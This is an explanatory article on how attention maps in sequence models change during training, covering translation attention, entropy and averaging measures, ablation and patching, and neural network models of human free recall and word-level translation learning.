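# How attention maps change during training on sequential tasks, and what they reveal about the learned algorithm

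## How to read an attention map across positions, output steps and training

An attention map is a grid of numbers recorded from a neural network as it processes a sequence, such as a sentence or a list of words. Each number, called an attention weight, measures how much one position of the input contributes to one step of the output. Researchers can see how the weights change during training by saving copies of the network at several points, called checkpoints, and drawing a map from each. In many of these series, the early maps are blurred or concentrated on nearby or recent positions, while the late ones show a clean line, with attention advancing one position per step. The line can suggest that the network has learned an algorithm for the task, meaning a definite series of operations leading from input to answer, but further tests support this interpretation in some cases and not in others.

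Attention maps became popular with neural machine translation. Earlier translation networks had an encoder, which compressed the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector (a list of numbers), and a decoder, which wrote the translation from that vector. They did badly on long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) kept one vector per source word and let the decoder use a different mixture of them for each word it wrote. The paper showed the mixing weights as greyscale grids, with English words along one side and French along the other. The strong weights lay mostly on the diagonal, but left it where the two languages order their words differently. For "European Economic Area", the weight jumped ahead to "Area" while the decoder wrote "zone", then moved back one word at a time.

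### From scores to weights

At output step $t$ the decoder holds a vector $d_t$, its hidden state, and the encoder has left a hidden state $e_s$ at every source position $s$ from 1 to $n$. The network first computes a score for each source position, a number that is large when $d_t$ and $e_s$ match well. A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. Last, the network multiplies each encoder state by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum $c_t$ on to the layers that choose the output. With the dot product as the score:

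$$\alpha_{t,s}=\frac{\exp(d_t\cdot e_s)}{\sum_{r=1}^{n}\exp(d_t\cdot e_r)},\qquad c_t=\sum_{s=1}^{n}\alpha_{t,s}\,e_s$$

Bahdanau and colleagues computed the score with a small neural network. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) tried alternatives, including the dot product. Salvatore and Zhang (2025) use the dot product in a model of how people recall word lists, in *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory*.

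Because attention weights depend exponentially on the scores, scaling up the scores can make a map look far more concentrated without changing the ranking of the positions. If one of four positions scores 1 point higher than the other three, which are tied, it gets a weight of 0.48. If all the scores triple, its lead grows to 3 points and its weight rises to 0.87.

The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, also has attention within a single sequence, or self-attention. Each position $i$ supplies three vectors, which the network computes with learned matrices: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Queries meet keys to produce the scores, and the weights then mix the values. A network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) must not draw on tokens that come later, so a causal mask sets their scores to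 minus infinity, and softmax turns those into weights of exactly zero. For $j \le i$:

$$\alpha_{i,j}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m=1}^{i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad z_i=\sum_{j=1}^{i}\alpha_{i,j}\,v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing as $d_k$ increases. Each layer of a transformer runs several of these computations in parallel, called attention heads, and each head has its own map. A modest network of 12 layers with 12 heads each therefore produces 144 maps for one input.

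Not every experiment uses softmax. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers with linear attention, which leaves out the exponential. Its attention weights can be negative and need not sum to 1.

Attention weights apply to positions, and a position's vector can hold information about more than the word at that position. The encoder of Bahdanau and colleagues reads the sentence in both directions, so each vector carries information about the whole sentence, with most emphasis on the neighbouring words. A weight of 0.9 on position 3 means that the decoder drew mostly on vector 3, but it may have used what that vector holds about other words.

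### Two clocks

Each output step, in which the network writes one word, adds one line of weights to the attention map. The network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed across all the output steps in a map. A training step is one update of those parameters, and thousands of these updates may separate two checkpoints. Salvatore and Zhang label their maps by epoch, which in their experiments is 5,000 training steps.

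The diagonal in a trained translation network shows attention moving over output steps, and by itself it contains no information about learning. To see what changed during training, we have to compare checkpoints, as with the shift from the end of the list to a diagonal in Salvatore and Zhang's smaller models. Words like "late" are ambiguous because they can refer to the last items of a list, the last steps of the output or the last weeks of training, so a sentence like "attention moves to earlier positions later on" has several meanings.

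### Diagonals and stripes

In an attention map with output steps in rows, top to bottom, and source positions in columns, left to right, copying a list produces a diagonal line. An encoder-decoder network that copies A B C D needs the first item at step 1, the second at step 2, and so on, which fills cells (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4). If the network must write the list backwards, the line runs from top right to bottom left. Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in networks they trained to reverse their output, as reported in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*.

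(Published maps don't agree on the axes. Bahdanau and colleagues put the source along the horizontal axis, Salvatore and Zhang along the vertical one. A diagonal is still a diagonal after the swap, but constant attention to the last items changes from a vertical band into a horizontal one.)

In a self-attention map, both axes run over the same sequence, so the main diagonal instead shows each position attending to itself. Suppose a transformer reads A B C D and a separator, then has to write A B C D again. At the separator, position 5, it must predict A, which is at position 1. At position 6, which holds the A it has just written, it must predict B, which is at position 2. Positions 7 and 8 likewise attend to positions 3 and 4. Each of these queries reaches back exactly four places, so the weights form a stripe four cells below the main diagonal, in the part of the grid that the causal mask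 leaves open. With six items, the stripe would be six cells below. The algorithm is the same step-by-step copying that produced the main diagonal before, applied to a different sequence layout.

In fixed-lag attention, a head attends a constant distance back, which appears on the map as a stripe parallel to the main diagonal. The shortest useful lag is one position, as in the previous-token head. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, identified one in a two-layer transformer by looking at its attention maps. Without a causal mask, the stripe can fall on either side of the main diagonal. *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (2019), a study of translation encoders, describes heads that attend to the preceding or following position and calls the pattern a parallel diagonal.

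A previous-token head attends one position back, so it counts as both local attention (weight on the closest positions) and sequential attention (weight that advances with each step). Local attention in this sense is a pattern that develops during training in a network that can attend anywhere. Luong and colleagues used the same term for an architecture whose decoder can attend only to a window of ten positions on either side of a chosen centre, so the design itself imposes locality.

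### Four items, three maps

Suppose an encoder-decoder network must repeat A B C D in order. The table shows three attention maps it might have. Each cell lists the weights on A, B, C and D, in that order.

| | Uniform | Weighted to the last items | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, correct item A | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Step 2, correct item B | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.05, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 |
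| Step 3, correct item C | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.85, 0.05 |
| Step 4, correct item D | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85 |
| Mean entropy | 1.39 | 1.09 | 0.59 |
| Mean weight on the correct position | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

Entropy measures how widely a row spreads its weight:

$$H_t=-\sum_{s=1}^{n}\alpha_{t,s}\ln\alpha_{t,s}$$

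A row's entropy is 0 when one position has all the weight and $\ln n$ when all $n$ positions have equal weight, so the uniform map has an entropy of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). In the map weighted to the last items, each row has an entropy of $2(0.10\times2.30) + 0.20\times1.61 + 0.60\times0.51 \approx 1.09$. The diagonal map has an entropy of 0.59, which would fall to 0 if all the weight were on the diagonal.

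The mean weight on the correct position, however, is 0.25 for both the end-weighted map and the uniform one. Any map with four identical rows gives this value, because the four correct cells include one from each column and the weights in a row sum to 1. A network can therefore concentrate its attention a good deal during training without getting any closer to a step-by-step method. Flipping the diagonal map left to right leaves the entropy at 0.59 but lowers the mean weight on the correct position to 0.05.

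Entropy does not show where a head attends. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) presents its own entropy curves with the warning that a lower value neither identifies what a head attends to nor implies better performance. Entropy is also hard to compare across sequence lengths, because its maximum, $\ln n$, rises with the number of positions $n$. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) divides entropy by this maximum, which puts every head on a scale from 0 to 1. In a causal map the maximum also differs from row to row, since the query at position $i$ can attend to only $i$ positions, and the first row always has entropy 0.

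The worst distortion in language models comes from the attention sink, a position (usually the first token) that receives a lot of weight regardless of its content. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports an average attention entropy of 1.21 for the language model LLaMA-8B with the first token included and 2.61 without it. Entropy in a language model could therefore fall during training because a sink is growing, even if attention over the other positions stays just as diffuse.

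Entropy is still useful for identifying when a head learns its pattern. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied a one-layer transformer learning a linear map and found that two of its eight heads learned the pattern for one row of the map. The entropy of those two heads dropped in the same stretch of training in which the error on that row fell to zero.

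Measuring the weight on the correct position requires knowing which position is correct. Gopalani and Hu know this because they set tasks such as summing neighbouring pairs of numbers, where each output depends on known inputs. They divide the weight on the correct cells by the total weight in the map, using absolute values because some weights are negative. For a softmax map with one correct position per row, this is the same quantity as in the table. The measure assumes a particular algorithm, so a network that solved the task correctly with a different one would score poorly.

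### What an average keeps

Most published maps are averages over many inputs, taken cell by cell. Averaging preserves patterns that depend only on position but hides those that depend on content. A previous-token head, for example, remains visible in an average. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) identifies one by its mean weight at a distance of one, over random tokens and over real text, though other heads also put substantial weight there. In Aitken and colleagues' word-for-word translation task, every input calls for the same diagonal, so the average represents each case well. It does not in their sorting task, because the letter that belongs first may be anywhere in the input. If a network perfectly sorts four letters given in random order, each of its maps has entropy 0, but the average map has 0.25 in every cell and entropy 1.39, the same as for a network that has learned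 nothing. Computing the entropy of each map before averaging is safer.

A blurred average from an early checkpoint could therefore mean either that the network spreads its attention on every input or that it attends sharply to different places on different inputs. Maps for individual inputs can show which is happening.

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced every map in several pretrained language models with its average over a corpus, so that the weights no longer depended on the input. Performance on six tasks fell by 8% on average, but the loss was uneven. For one version of the model RoBERTa, the score for tagging parts of speech stayed at 0.93, while the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 0.47 to 0.31. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, did something similar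 in the middle of training. They froze the quarter of heads whose maps varied least between inputs, and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) ended up only 0.77% higher. The increase was nearly twice as large when they chose the heads at random.

Averaged attention maps can become less representative of a model's real attention during training, which complicates comparisons between checkpoints. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, averaged attention across a corpus by token type, as in "from this word to that word". Early in the training of three Pythia language models, replacing the real attention on frequent tokens with these averages barely affected performance. Later, the averages were no longer adequate replacements because the models had come to rely on the particular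 context.

### Does a new map mean a new algorithm?

An attention map can change during training even when the computation stays essentially the same. If the vectors at two positions are nearly identical, weight can move from one to the other and leave the sum $c_t$ almost unchanged. The computation can also change while attention stays the same, because later layers can learn a new use for the information they receive. Networks with different maps can also reach equal accuracy. Since maps alone can't show whether the computation has changed, researchers intervene on the network.

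Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over a dataset, and measures what the network can no longer do. If performance collapses, the network needed that component, at least on the inputs tested.

Patching replaces an internal quantity in one run, such as a head's attention map, with the value saved from another run or checkpoint. If a failing run succeeds when given the map from a successful run, that map is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether the behaviour depends on the successful run's map, which it does if the successful run then fails.

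Ablation and patching can disagree when heads are redundant, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If either of two heads can supply the right word, removing one barely changes the output because the other compensates, but patching either head's output from a working run into a failing one restores the right word. Ablation alone would therefore suggest that both heads are dispensable, while patching alone would suggest that each is decisive. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same disagreement mathematically in an idealised model. Real backup heads tend to compensate only partly, though. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that they replace about 70% of the missing head's contribution, so removing a head still has a noticeable effect.

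## Free recall of word lists: attention moves from the end of the list to a diagonal

In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words one at a time and then name as many as they can, in any order. The order of the list still affects their answers. They remember the first few words (the primacy effect) and the last few (the recency effect) better than the middle ones. After naming one word, they tend to name another that was close to it in the list (temporal contiguity), more often the next word than the previous one.

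Salvatore and Zhang trained translation-style networks on the same task and followed their attention maps through training. A diagonal is largely predictable when a network has to copy a list, because the task fixes the order of the output. Free recall allows the words in any order, so a diagonal there needs another explanation.

Three curves describe the order of recall in both people and networks. The serial position curve shows the share of words recalled from each place in the list. The probability of first recall shows where recall starts. The conditional response probability shows how likely each jump between successively recalled words is, based on its lag, which is the second word's place in the list minus the first's. It is the number of jumps with a given lag divided by the number of times a jump with that lag was possible. A jump from word 5 to word 6 has a lag of +1, and one from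 word 5 to word 4 has a lag of −1.

### The network and its training

The encoder and decoder are recurrent networks. Each takes in one word at a time and computes its new hidden state from that word and its previous state. The decoder starts from the encoder's final state, $e_{14}$ for a 14-word list, and at each later step takes in the word it has just recalled. The attention scores are dot products between hidden states, with no learned query or key matrices, so to attend to a position the decoder must produce a hidden state $d_t$ that aligns with the encoder's state there.

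Another layer combines $d_t$ with the attention sum $c_t$ into a final state $\hat d_t$. According to the preprint by Salvatore and Zhang, the network then picks a word by measuring the cosine similarity between $\hat d_t$ and every encoder state, mixing the stored word vectors in proportion to those similarities, and converting the mixture into a word. They chose this rule to mimic a model of human memory and to restrict recall to words from the list, but it makes the attention maps harder to interpret, since they don't show this second comparison.

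Training had two stages. The networks first practised on 50,000 random 14-word lists, with a loss that compared the recalled and studied words as sets, ignoring order. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of +1 for each correct word, −1 for each wrong one and −0.5 for repeating a word already recalled correctly. A perfect recall earns 14, in any order. This second stage ran for 50,000 iterations of four lists each. The maps are labelled by 5,000-step epochs of this stage, so the epoch 0 map comes from a network that had already practised the task, and its pattern does not simply reflect random parameters.

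### From the second half of the list to the first word

Salvatore and Zhang trained networks with hidden states of 32, 64 and 128 units. In the 32-unit network at epoch 0, the attention weight at the first recall step is spread over the second half of the list. Over the following epochs it moves towards the beginning, and by the end of training most of it is on the first word. After recalling that word, the network attends to the second, then the third, so the map shows a diagonal.

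The early preference for late positions probably doesn't require a learned strategy. The decoder starts from $e_{14}$, and its state is likely to still resemble $e_{14}$ after one update. Encoder states from shortly before the end of the list should also give high dot products, because they share most of their recent words with $e_{14}$. To attend to position 1 instead, the decoder has to learn to move its state towards the one the encoder had 13 words earlier, with only a start signal as input.

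The maps are averages over all trials, so some of the blur at epoch 0 may come from sharp attention to different words on different lists. Grouping the early trials by the first word recalled and averaging within each group would show how much. This is less of a concern for the final maps, because by then the network recalls almost every list in the same order.

The recall curves change in a similar way. Over epochs 0 to 2, the network recalls words from the end of the list best and makes a fair number of backward jumps. Both patterns soon fade. The fully trained network starts at the first word with near certainty and then almost always recalls the next one. Its average reward approaches 14. Salvatore and Zhang found the early recency and backward jumps in repeated runs with different starting parameters.

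They also compared the curves with those of 171 young adults who had studied 16-word lists and had 75 seconds to recall each. The average person resembles the half-trained network more than the finished one, with both recency and backward jumps. Only a small share of people, among the top performers, recall strictly forward from the first word. (Transformer language models show some human-like recall curves too, although nobody trained them on memory tasks.)

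The main behavioural curves come from the 128-unit network and the moving attention comes from the smaller ones, so together they don't show that recall moved to the start of the list because attention did. The 64-unit network partly links the two changes, since it makes backward jumps early in training and its attention also shifts.

### Why begin at the first word?

Salvatore and Zhang explain the forward order with the Context Maintenance and Retrieval model, or CMR, a mathematical model of human recall. Psychologists developed it to fit behavioural data, with no thought of translation networks. It assumes that people carry a mental context, a vector that drifts as new words arrive and so retains a fading trace of recent ones. When word $i$ arrives, the context changes from $u_{i-1}$ to

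$$u_i=\rho\,u_{i-1}+\beta\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the word's own vector, $\beta$ sets the speed of the drift and $\rho$ keeps the length of the context at 1. The model links each word to the context just before it, so word $i$ goes with $u_{i-1}$. During recall, a word's chance of coming to mind rises exponentially with the dot product between its linked context and the current one.

Suppose $\beta=0.6$ and different words have perpendicular vectors, which makes $\rho=0.8$. Neighbouring contexts then have a dot product of 0.8, and each further step apart multiplies the dot product by 0.8. At the end of a 14-word list, the current context $u_{14}$ has a dot product of 0.8 with the context linked to the last word and $0.8^{14}$, or about 0.04, with the context linked to the first. Recall therefore tends to start near the end of the list. *Predictive representations* (2024) gives the same explanation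 of recency for CMR's predecessor, the temporal context model.

Recalling a word changes the context again. If the person recalls word $i$ at step $t$, the recall context $w_t$ becomes

$$w_{t+1}=\rho' w_t+\beta'\big[(1-\gamma)\,x_i+\gamma\,u_{i-1}\big]$$

where $\rho'$ and $\beta'$ play the same roles as before. The term $x_i$ is the word's own vector again, as during study. The term $u_{i-1}$ is the context in which the person first met the word, and its return is what *Formal models of memory based on temporally-varying representations* (2022) calls a "jump back in time". The parameter $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. With the numbers above, the two terms match the contexts linked to the neighbouring words as follows:

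| Term brought back by recalling word $i$ | Word $i-2$ | Word $i-1$ | Word $i+1$ | Word $i+2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word's own vector, $x_i$ | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Its study context, $u_{i-1}$ | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The word's own vector, $x_i$, entered the context only when the word appeared, so it is part of the contexts linked to later words but not those linked to earlier ones. It therefore always favours a forward jump, while the study context favours both directions equally. A person can make forward jumps more reliable by relying on $x_i$, but no value of $\gamma$ makes these two terms favour a backward jump.

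This is why working backward from the last word does worse in CMR, even though the last word is the easiest to start from. From word 13, for example, the only cue that leads back to word 12 is just as likely to lead forward to word 14, which the person has already recalled. Going forward from the middle of the list would miss the earlier words. Starting at the first word takes a large change of context, but the reliable cue then leads through the whole list with little risk of skipping a word.

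The argument depends on how CMR works, because a system that could move freely to any stored context could recall in another order just as well, as Salvatore and Zhang acknowledge. Their trained networks recall in forward order, which they take as evidence that the networks share CMR's constraints. To support this, they derive a match between attention and CMR. Attention returns an average of encoder states, weighted by a softmax over dot products with the current decoder state, and the context that CMR retrieves, averaged over the words it might just have recalled, has the same form.

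CMR and the trained 32-unit network use the same formula to look up old states by similarity, but they look up different positions. On a single trial, CMR brings back one context, that of the word just recalled, whereas the network attends to the word it is about to recall. The derivation therefore establishes less about the diagonal than the shared formula might suggest.

### A larger network keeps attending to the last word

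The 128-unit network also ends up recalling forward from the first word. Its recall curves show the starting point moving from the end of the list to the beginning during training, but in its attention maps, the first recall step puts its weight on the last position at epoch 0 and still does at the end of training.

Salvatore and Zhang infer that the larger hidden state can keep the start of the list available throughout study, so the decoder doesn't need attention to retrieve it. They compare the size of the hidden state to a person's working memory, and attention to episodic memory, the recollection of particular past events. The 64-unit network falls in between. It approaches the forward pattern sooner than the 32-unit network, but its final diagonal is fainter, with more attention weight on other positions.

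The inference is plausible, but the maps alone can't establish it. The encoder computed $e_{14}$ from the whole list, so attention to the last position can provide the first word if $e_{14}$ retains it. That attention adds little new information, though, because the decoder started from $e_{14}$. The map rules out a large contribution from $e_1$ at the first step, but it doesn't show whether information about the start of the list comes through the attention sum or through the decoder's own state.

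It is also unclear what information the hidden state must carry. Under the output rule, the network can output the first word if its final state $\hat d_1$ is more similar to $e_1$ than to the other encoder states. The hidden state could store the word itself. It could instead store a marker for "first position", based on what first states have in common whatever the word, since the encoder always computes $e_1$ from the same blank initial state. The network would then find the word through the second comparison, which is outside the attention map.

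To tell these explanations apart, one could let the network study a list, then replace $e_1$ in the second comparison with the first state from another list, leaving the decoder unchanged. If $\hat d_1$ matches the substitute just as well, the network is using a marker of position. If the match gets much worse, $\hat d_1$ was carrying something specific to the original word.

A network can show primacy in recall without attending to the first position, as the 128-unit network does. The reverse occurs in language models with attention sinks, where the first token receives heavy weight whatever its content.

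### Networks trained without attention

Salvatore and Zhang also trained networks without the attention mechanism. They call this an ablation, but it differs from disabling attention in a finished network, because a network that never had attention may learn another method during training. The comparison therefore shows whether a network of a given size needs attention to learn the task, not whether a particular trained network uses it.

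Networks with attention recalled more words at the two smaller sizes but not at the largest. The tests were one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which rank the differences between paired results and ask whether those favouring attention outweigh the rest:

| Hidden units | $W$ | Pairs | $p$ | Effect size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 91 | 13 | 0.000122 | 0.986 | Attention improves recall |
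| 64 | 91 | 13 | 0.000122 | 0.993 | Attention improves recall |
| 128 | 29 | 13 | 0.878 | −0.363 | No benefit found |

With 13 pairs, the highest possible value of $W$ is 91, so the networks with attention did better in every pair at 32 and at 64 units. The $p$-value is $1/2^{13}$, the smallest this test can give. At 128 units the ranks slightly favor the networks without attention, and there is no sign of the deficit those networks had at the smaller sizes, though a one-sided test can't prove that the two kinds of network are equal.

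At 32 units, the networks without attention recalled almost nothing, which is the best evidence that the attention shown in the 32-unit maps is necessary for recall. At 64 units, they recalled fewer words than the networks with attention, but by the end of training they also recalled the list forward from the beginning, so forward order can develop without attention. Salvatore and Zhang suggest that a network without attention can start with the first word only by keeping it in the hidden state, and that this is harder with a smaller state.

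The result at 128 units supports their account of the large network, because it shows that a hidden state of that size is enough for the task. The evidence is indirect, though, because a 128-unit network trained with attention might still use it, even at the first step, despite being able to learn the task without it. Patching would test this more directly, by forcing the trained network's first-step attention onto another position and checking whether it still begins with the first word.

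Removing attention also removed almost all backward jumps, at every stage of training. In networks with attention, such jumps appear early and then fade. Further simulations indicated that attention's extra parameters do not explain this difference. Salvatore and Zhang compare the results with data from 10 people with amnesia after damage to the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus, and 16 healthy people. The patients recalled fewer words and made far fewer backward jumps. In CMR, backward jumps depend on the return of the study context, so the parallel supports the idea that attention plays a similar role in the network.

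### Two ways to recall in order

A network can also learn to recall forward without anything like CMR's drifting context. Li, Jensen, Zhang, Lu and Mattar (2026), in *A neural network model of free recall learns multiple memory strategies*, trained hundreds of recurrent networks on free recall and sorted them by strategy. (Qiong Zhang is an author of both studies.) Some networks had hidden states that behaved like a drifting context, and these recalled either mostly forward or mostly backward. Others recalled forward using an index code, which represents each item's position in the list regardless of what the item is.

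Li and colleagues compare the index code to the memory palace, a technique in which a person imagines placing one item at each stop along a familiar route, then recalls the items by imagining walking the route again. The comparison is loose because the networks had no spatial information and their "route" is a one-way sequence of list positions.

An earlier conference paper by the same group, *Modeling Multiplicity of Strategies in Free Recall with Neural Networks* (2024), describes the design. A recurrent network with 128 units saves its hidden state after each item. At recall, it uses what is effectively attention: it compares its current state with the saved ones, averages the saved states weighted by similarity, and feeds the result back into itself. The reward was +1 for each correct recall and −1 for each error or repeat.

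Forward recall doesn't show whether a network uses an index code or a drifting context, because CMR's best policy also goes forward. Li, Jensen and colleagues make this point about behaviour in their reply to the journal's reviewers, and it applies to attention maps as well. Either method can make a network look up the saved states in order, which produces a diagonal. To tell the methods apart, the researchers had to examine the contents of the saved states.

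The 2024 paper did so by plotting the path of the hidden state across different lists. In one group of networks, the path was nearly the same whatever the items were, during both study and recall. Such a network can recall a list by repeating its usual sequence of states, each of which retrieves the item presented at that point during study. In the other group, the path changed with the items, and a decoder (a separate program trained to read information from the hidden state) could identify the item much better than its place in the list.

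The 2026 study used several measures, with 20 networks for each training setting. Its supplement reports that, across 405 networks, a decoder could read list positions more accurately from the hidden states of networks that favoured forward jumps (a correlation of 0.93). Decoding accuracy for item identity also rose with forward recall (0.89), so the networks didn't give up information about items in exchange for positions, and the first correlation alone isn't enough to treat forward recall as a sign of the index code. However, item identity explained a smaller share of the variation in the hidden states of forward-recalling networks (a correlation of −0.48).

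The networks were sorted into strategies using both their behaviour and the decoding results, so the difference between the groups in how well positions can be decoded is partly a result of the sorting. Changes in training that push networks from one strategy to the other are stronger evidence.

One such change was to erase part of the hidden state between study and recall. In the 2024 paper, the more noise the researchers injected at that point, the more networks learned to recall forward. Without noise, networks tended to begin with the last items, which were still fresh in the hidden state, and work backward. Noise removed that starting point, and they came to rely on list positions. The later study found that erasing the hidden state encouraged the index code, and it compares the procedure to a delay or a distracting task.

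Salvatore and Zhang passed the final encoder state to the decoder intact, and their 128-unit network still recalled the list in forward order. An intact hidden state of that size therefore doesn't determine the direction of recall. The two designs differ in several ways, including the practice stage before reinforcement learning and the penalty for repeats, and it isn't clear which difference matters. Erasing the hidden state before recall would, however, be a good test of the explanation of the 128-unit maps. If that network stores the start of the list in its hidden state, erasing the state should stop it from beginning with the first word. A network trained with its state erased before recall might then develop the attention to position 1 that the 32-unit network shows.

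Li, Jensen and colleagues also gave networks an external context, a signal that drifted slowly during study and was unrelated to the items. They trained 20 networks at each of four signal strengths, erasing most of the hidden state before recall. At higher signal strengths, fewer networks learned the index code and more behaved like temporal context models. The networks seem to have used this context instead of learning their own code for position.

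Networks performed better and were more likely to learn the index code when the signal's values during recall matched those during study. Networks trained with matching signals did worse if the signals differed at test. The tendency to use an index code was strongest in networks that received the same sequence of signals in every trial, during both study and recall. Such a sequence effectively labels each position, so one would expect this result if the networks use whatever reliably marks a place in the list.

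A variant of the network stored a separate key and value for each memory. The keys, which determine what the network retrieves, mostly represented position in the list. The values mostly represented the item, but they also held some information about position. This split resembles the position and content components that other researchers have found in the hidden states of translation networks. In a network like this, a diagonal in the attention map would show the network stepping through positions and retrieving the items through their values.

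The same group looked for the three strategies in recall data from 200 young adults. Some individuals' jumps resembled those of each kind of network, and people who favoured forward jumps recalled more words. But the group picked the matching individuals by hand from behavioural scores, and behaviour can't show whether a forward recaller uses positions or a drifting context. The best networks in the study used an index code, but they had an advantage over people because their memory was cleared before each new list. With several lists in memory at once, items that shared a position could interfere with one another, and a context that identifies the list might work better.

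## Translation and copying: what has to be learned before the diagonal appears

Unlike free recall, translation and copying largely fix the order of the output, so a diagonal is expected in the trained network, but how it develops during training is harder to explain. An untrained network spreads its attention almost evenly over the source, so its output layers receive only a blend of the whole sentence. Shifting attention to the right word lowers the error only if those layers can already turn that word into the correct output.

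Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, proposed that the network learns which words translate to which before it learns where to attend. Even from a blend of all the source words, it can learn which input words tend to occur with which output words. Once it has learned some of these pairings, they draw attention to the right positions. The main experiments used recurrent encoder-decoder networks with one attention head.

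### The lexical probe

Let $N$ stand for the layers that turn the attention sum $c_t$ and the decoder state $d_t$ into word probabilities. The lexical probe replaces the sum with a single encoder state:

$$\beta_{t,s}=N(e_s,d_t)_{y_t}$$

The subscript selects the probability of the correct word $y_t$. A value of 0.9 at position 3 means the network would give the correct word a probability of 0.9 if it attended only to position 3. As long as $e_s$ mainly describes the word at position $s$, the probe measures how well the network can translate that one word.

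The chain rule shows why attention should move towards positions where the probe is high. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the correct word's log probability with respect to $c_t$, training pushes the score of position $s$ in proportion to

$$\alpha_{t,s}\; g_t\cdot(e_s-c_t)$$

A score therefore rises when its encoder state would help predict the correct word more than the current mixture does. In an untrained network, $g_t$ has no consistent relation to the right position, so the score gradients from different sentences largely cancel. Later in training they add up, though uniform attention over $n$ positions scales each one by $1/n$.

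This is a rule of thumb, and Snell and colleagues give an example where it fails, with three source positions and three possible output words. Attention to position 1 alone gives the correct word a probability of 1/3. Attention to position 2 alone or position 3 alone makes a different wrong word so likely that the correct one gets less than 1%. But an equal mixture of positions 2 and 3 cancels the two errors and raises the correct word's probability to 86%. The best attention map therefore puts no weight on position 1, even though it has the highest probe value. Such cases seem to be rare in real data.

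### A count on two sentence pairs

Snell and colleagues use a simplified network to study what a model can learn about words while its attention is uniform. The network averages the source word vectors and applies one linear layer. At the start of training, its updates depend on the same table of counts that IBM Model 1, a statistical translation method from 1993, builds in its first pass.

The table has a row for each input word and a column for each output word. Whenever two words occur in the same sentence pair, IBM Model 1 adds $1/n$ to their cell, where $n$ is the number of source words. Take the German-English pairs "das Haus" / "the house" and "das Buch" / "the book". Each source sentence has two words, so each co-occurrence adds 0.5:

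| | the | house | book |
|---|---|---|---|
| das | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Haus | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Buch | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Dividing each row by its total gives translation probabilities. "Das" translates to "house" with probability 0.25, and "Haus" translates to "house" with probability 0.5. Dividing each of these by their sum gives "das" 1/3 of the responsibility for "house" in the first pair and "Haus" 2/3. Responsibility for "the" is split equally, because both words translate to it with probability 0.5. A second pass breaks this tie by counting again with the new shares in place of the uniform 0.5, which raises the share of "das" to 58%.

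In the stripped-down network, with very long word vectors, the score linking input word $i$ to output word $o$ initially changes at the rate $2(C_{i,o}-\bar C_i)$, where $C_{i,o}$ is the count and $\bar C_i$ is the mean of its row. For "the", the rate is 0.67 from "das" and 0.33 from "Haus". For "house", it is −0.33 from "das" and 0.33 from "Haus". If attention went to the input word with the higher rate, it would go to position 1 for the first output word and position 2 for the second, forming a diagonal even though the counts contain no information about word order.

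### Training with attention frozen

If word knowledge comes first, it should develop even in a network that cannot learn attention. Snell and colleagues trained networks with the attention weights fixed at uniform, then compared the lexical probe with the attention of normally trained networks. They measured how often the most-attended position was among the top 5% of positions by probe value. In a sentence of 20 words or fewer, this is only the top position.

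| Dataset | Probe under uniform attention | Probe under normal training | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT14 (German to English) | 36 | 55 | 7 |
| Multi30k (English to German) | 31 | 49 | 7 |
| News Commentary (Italian to Portuguese) | 29 | 52 | 6 |
| IMDB (film review sentiment) | 53 | 60 | 5 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 20 | 25 | 8 |

The 36% agreement on IWSLT14 is well above chance, but it leaves much of the network's attention unexplained. A second normally trained network reaches the same agreement with the first one's final attention when it predicts about 36% of words correctly, compared with 67% at the end of training. The frozen network's word knowledge therefore predicts mature attention about as well as a real attention map from an early checkpoint does. Agreement rises and then falls as the frozen network trains, and the table gives the maximum.

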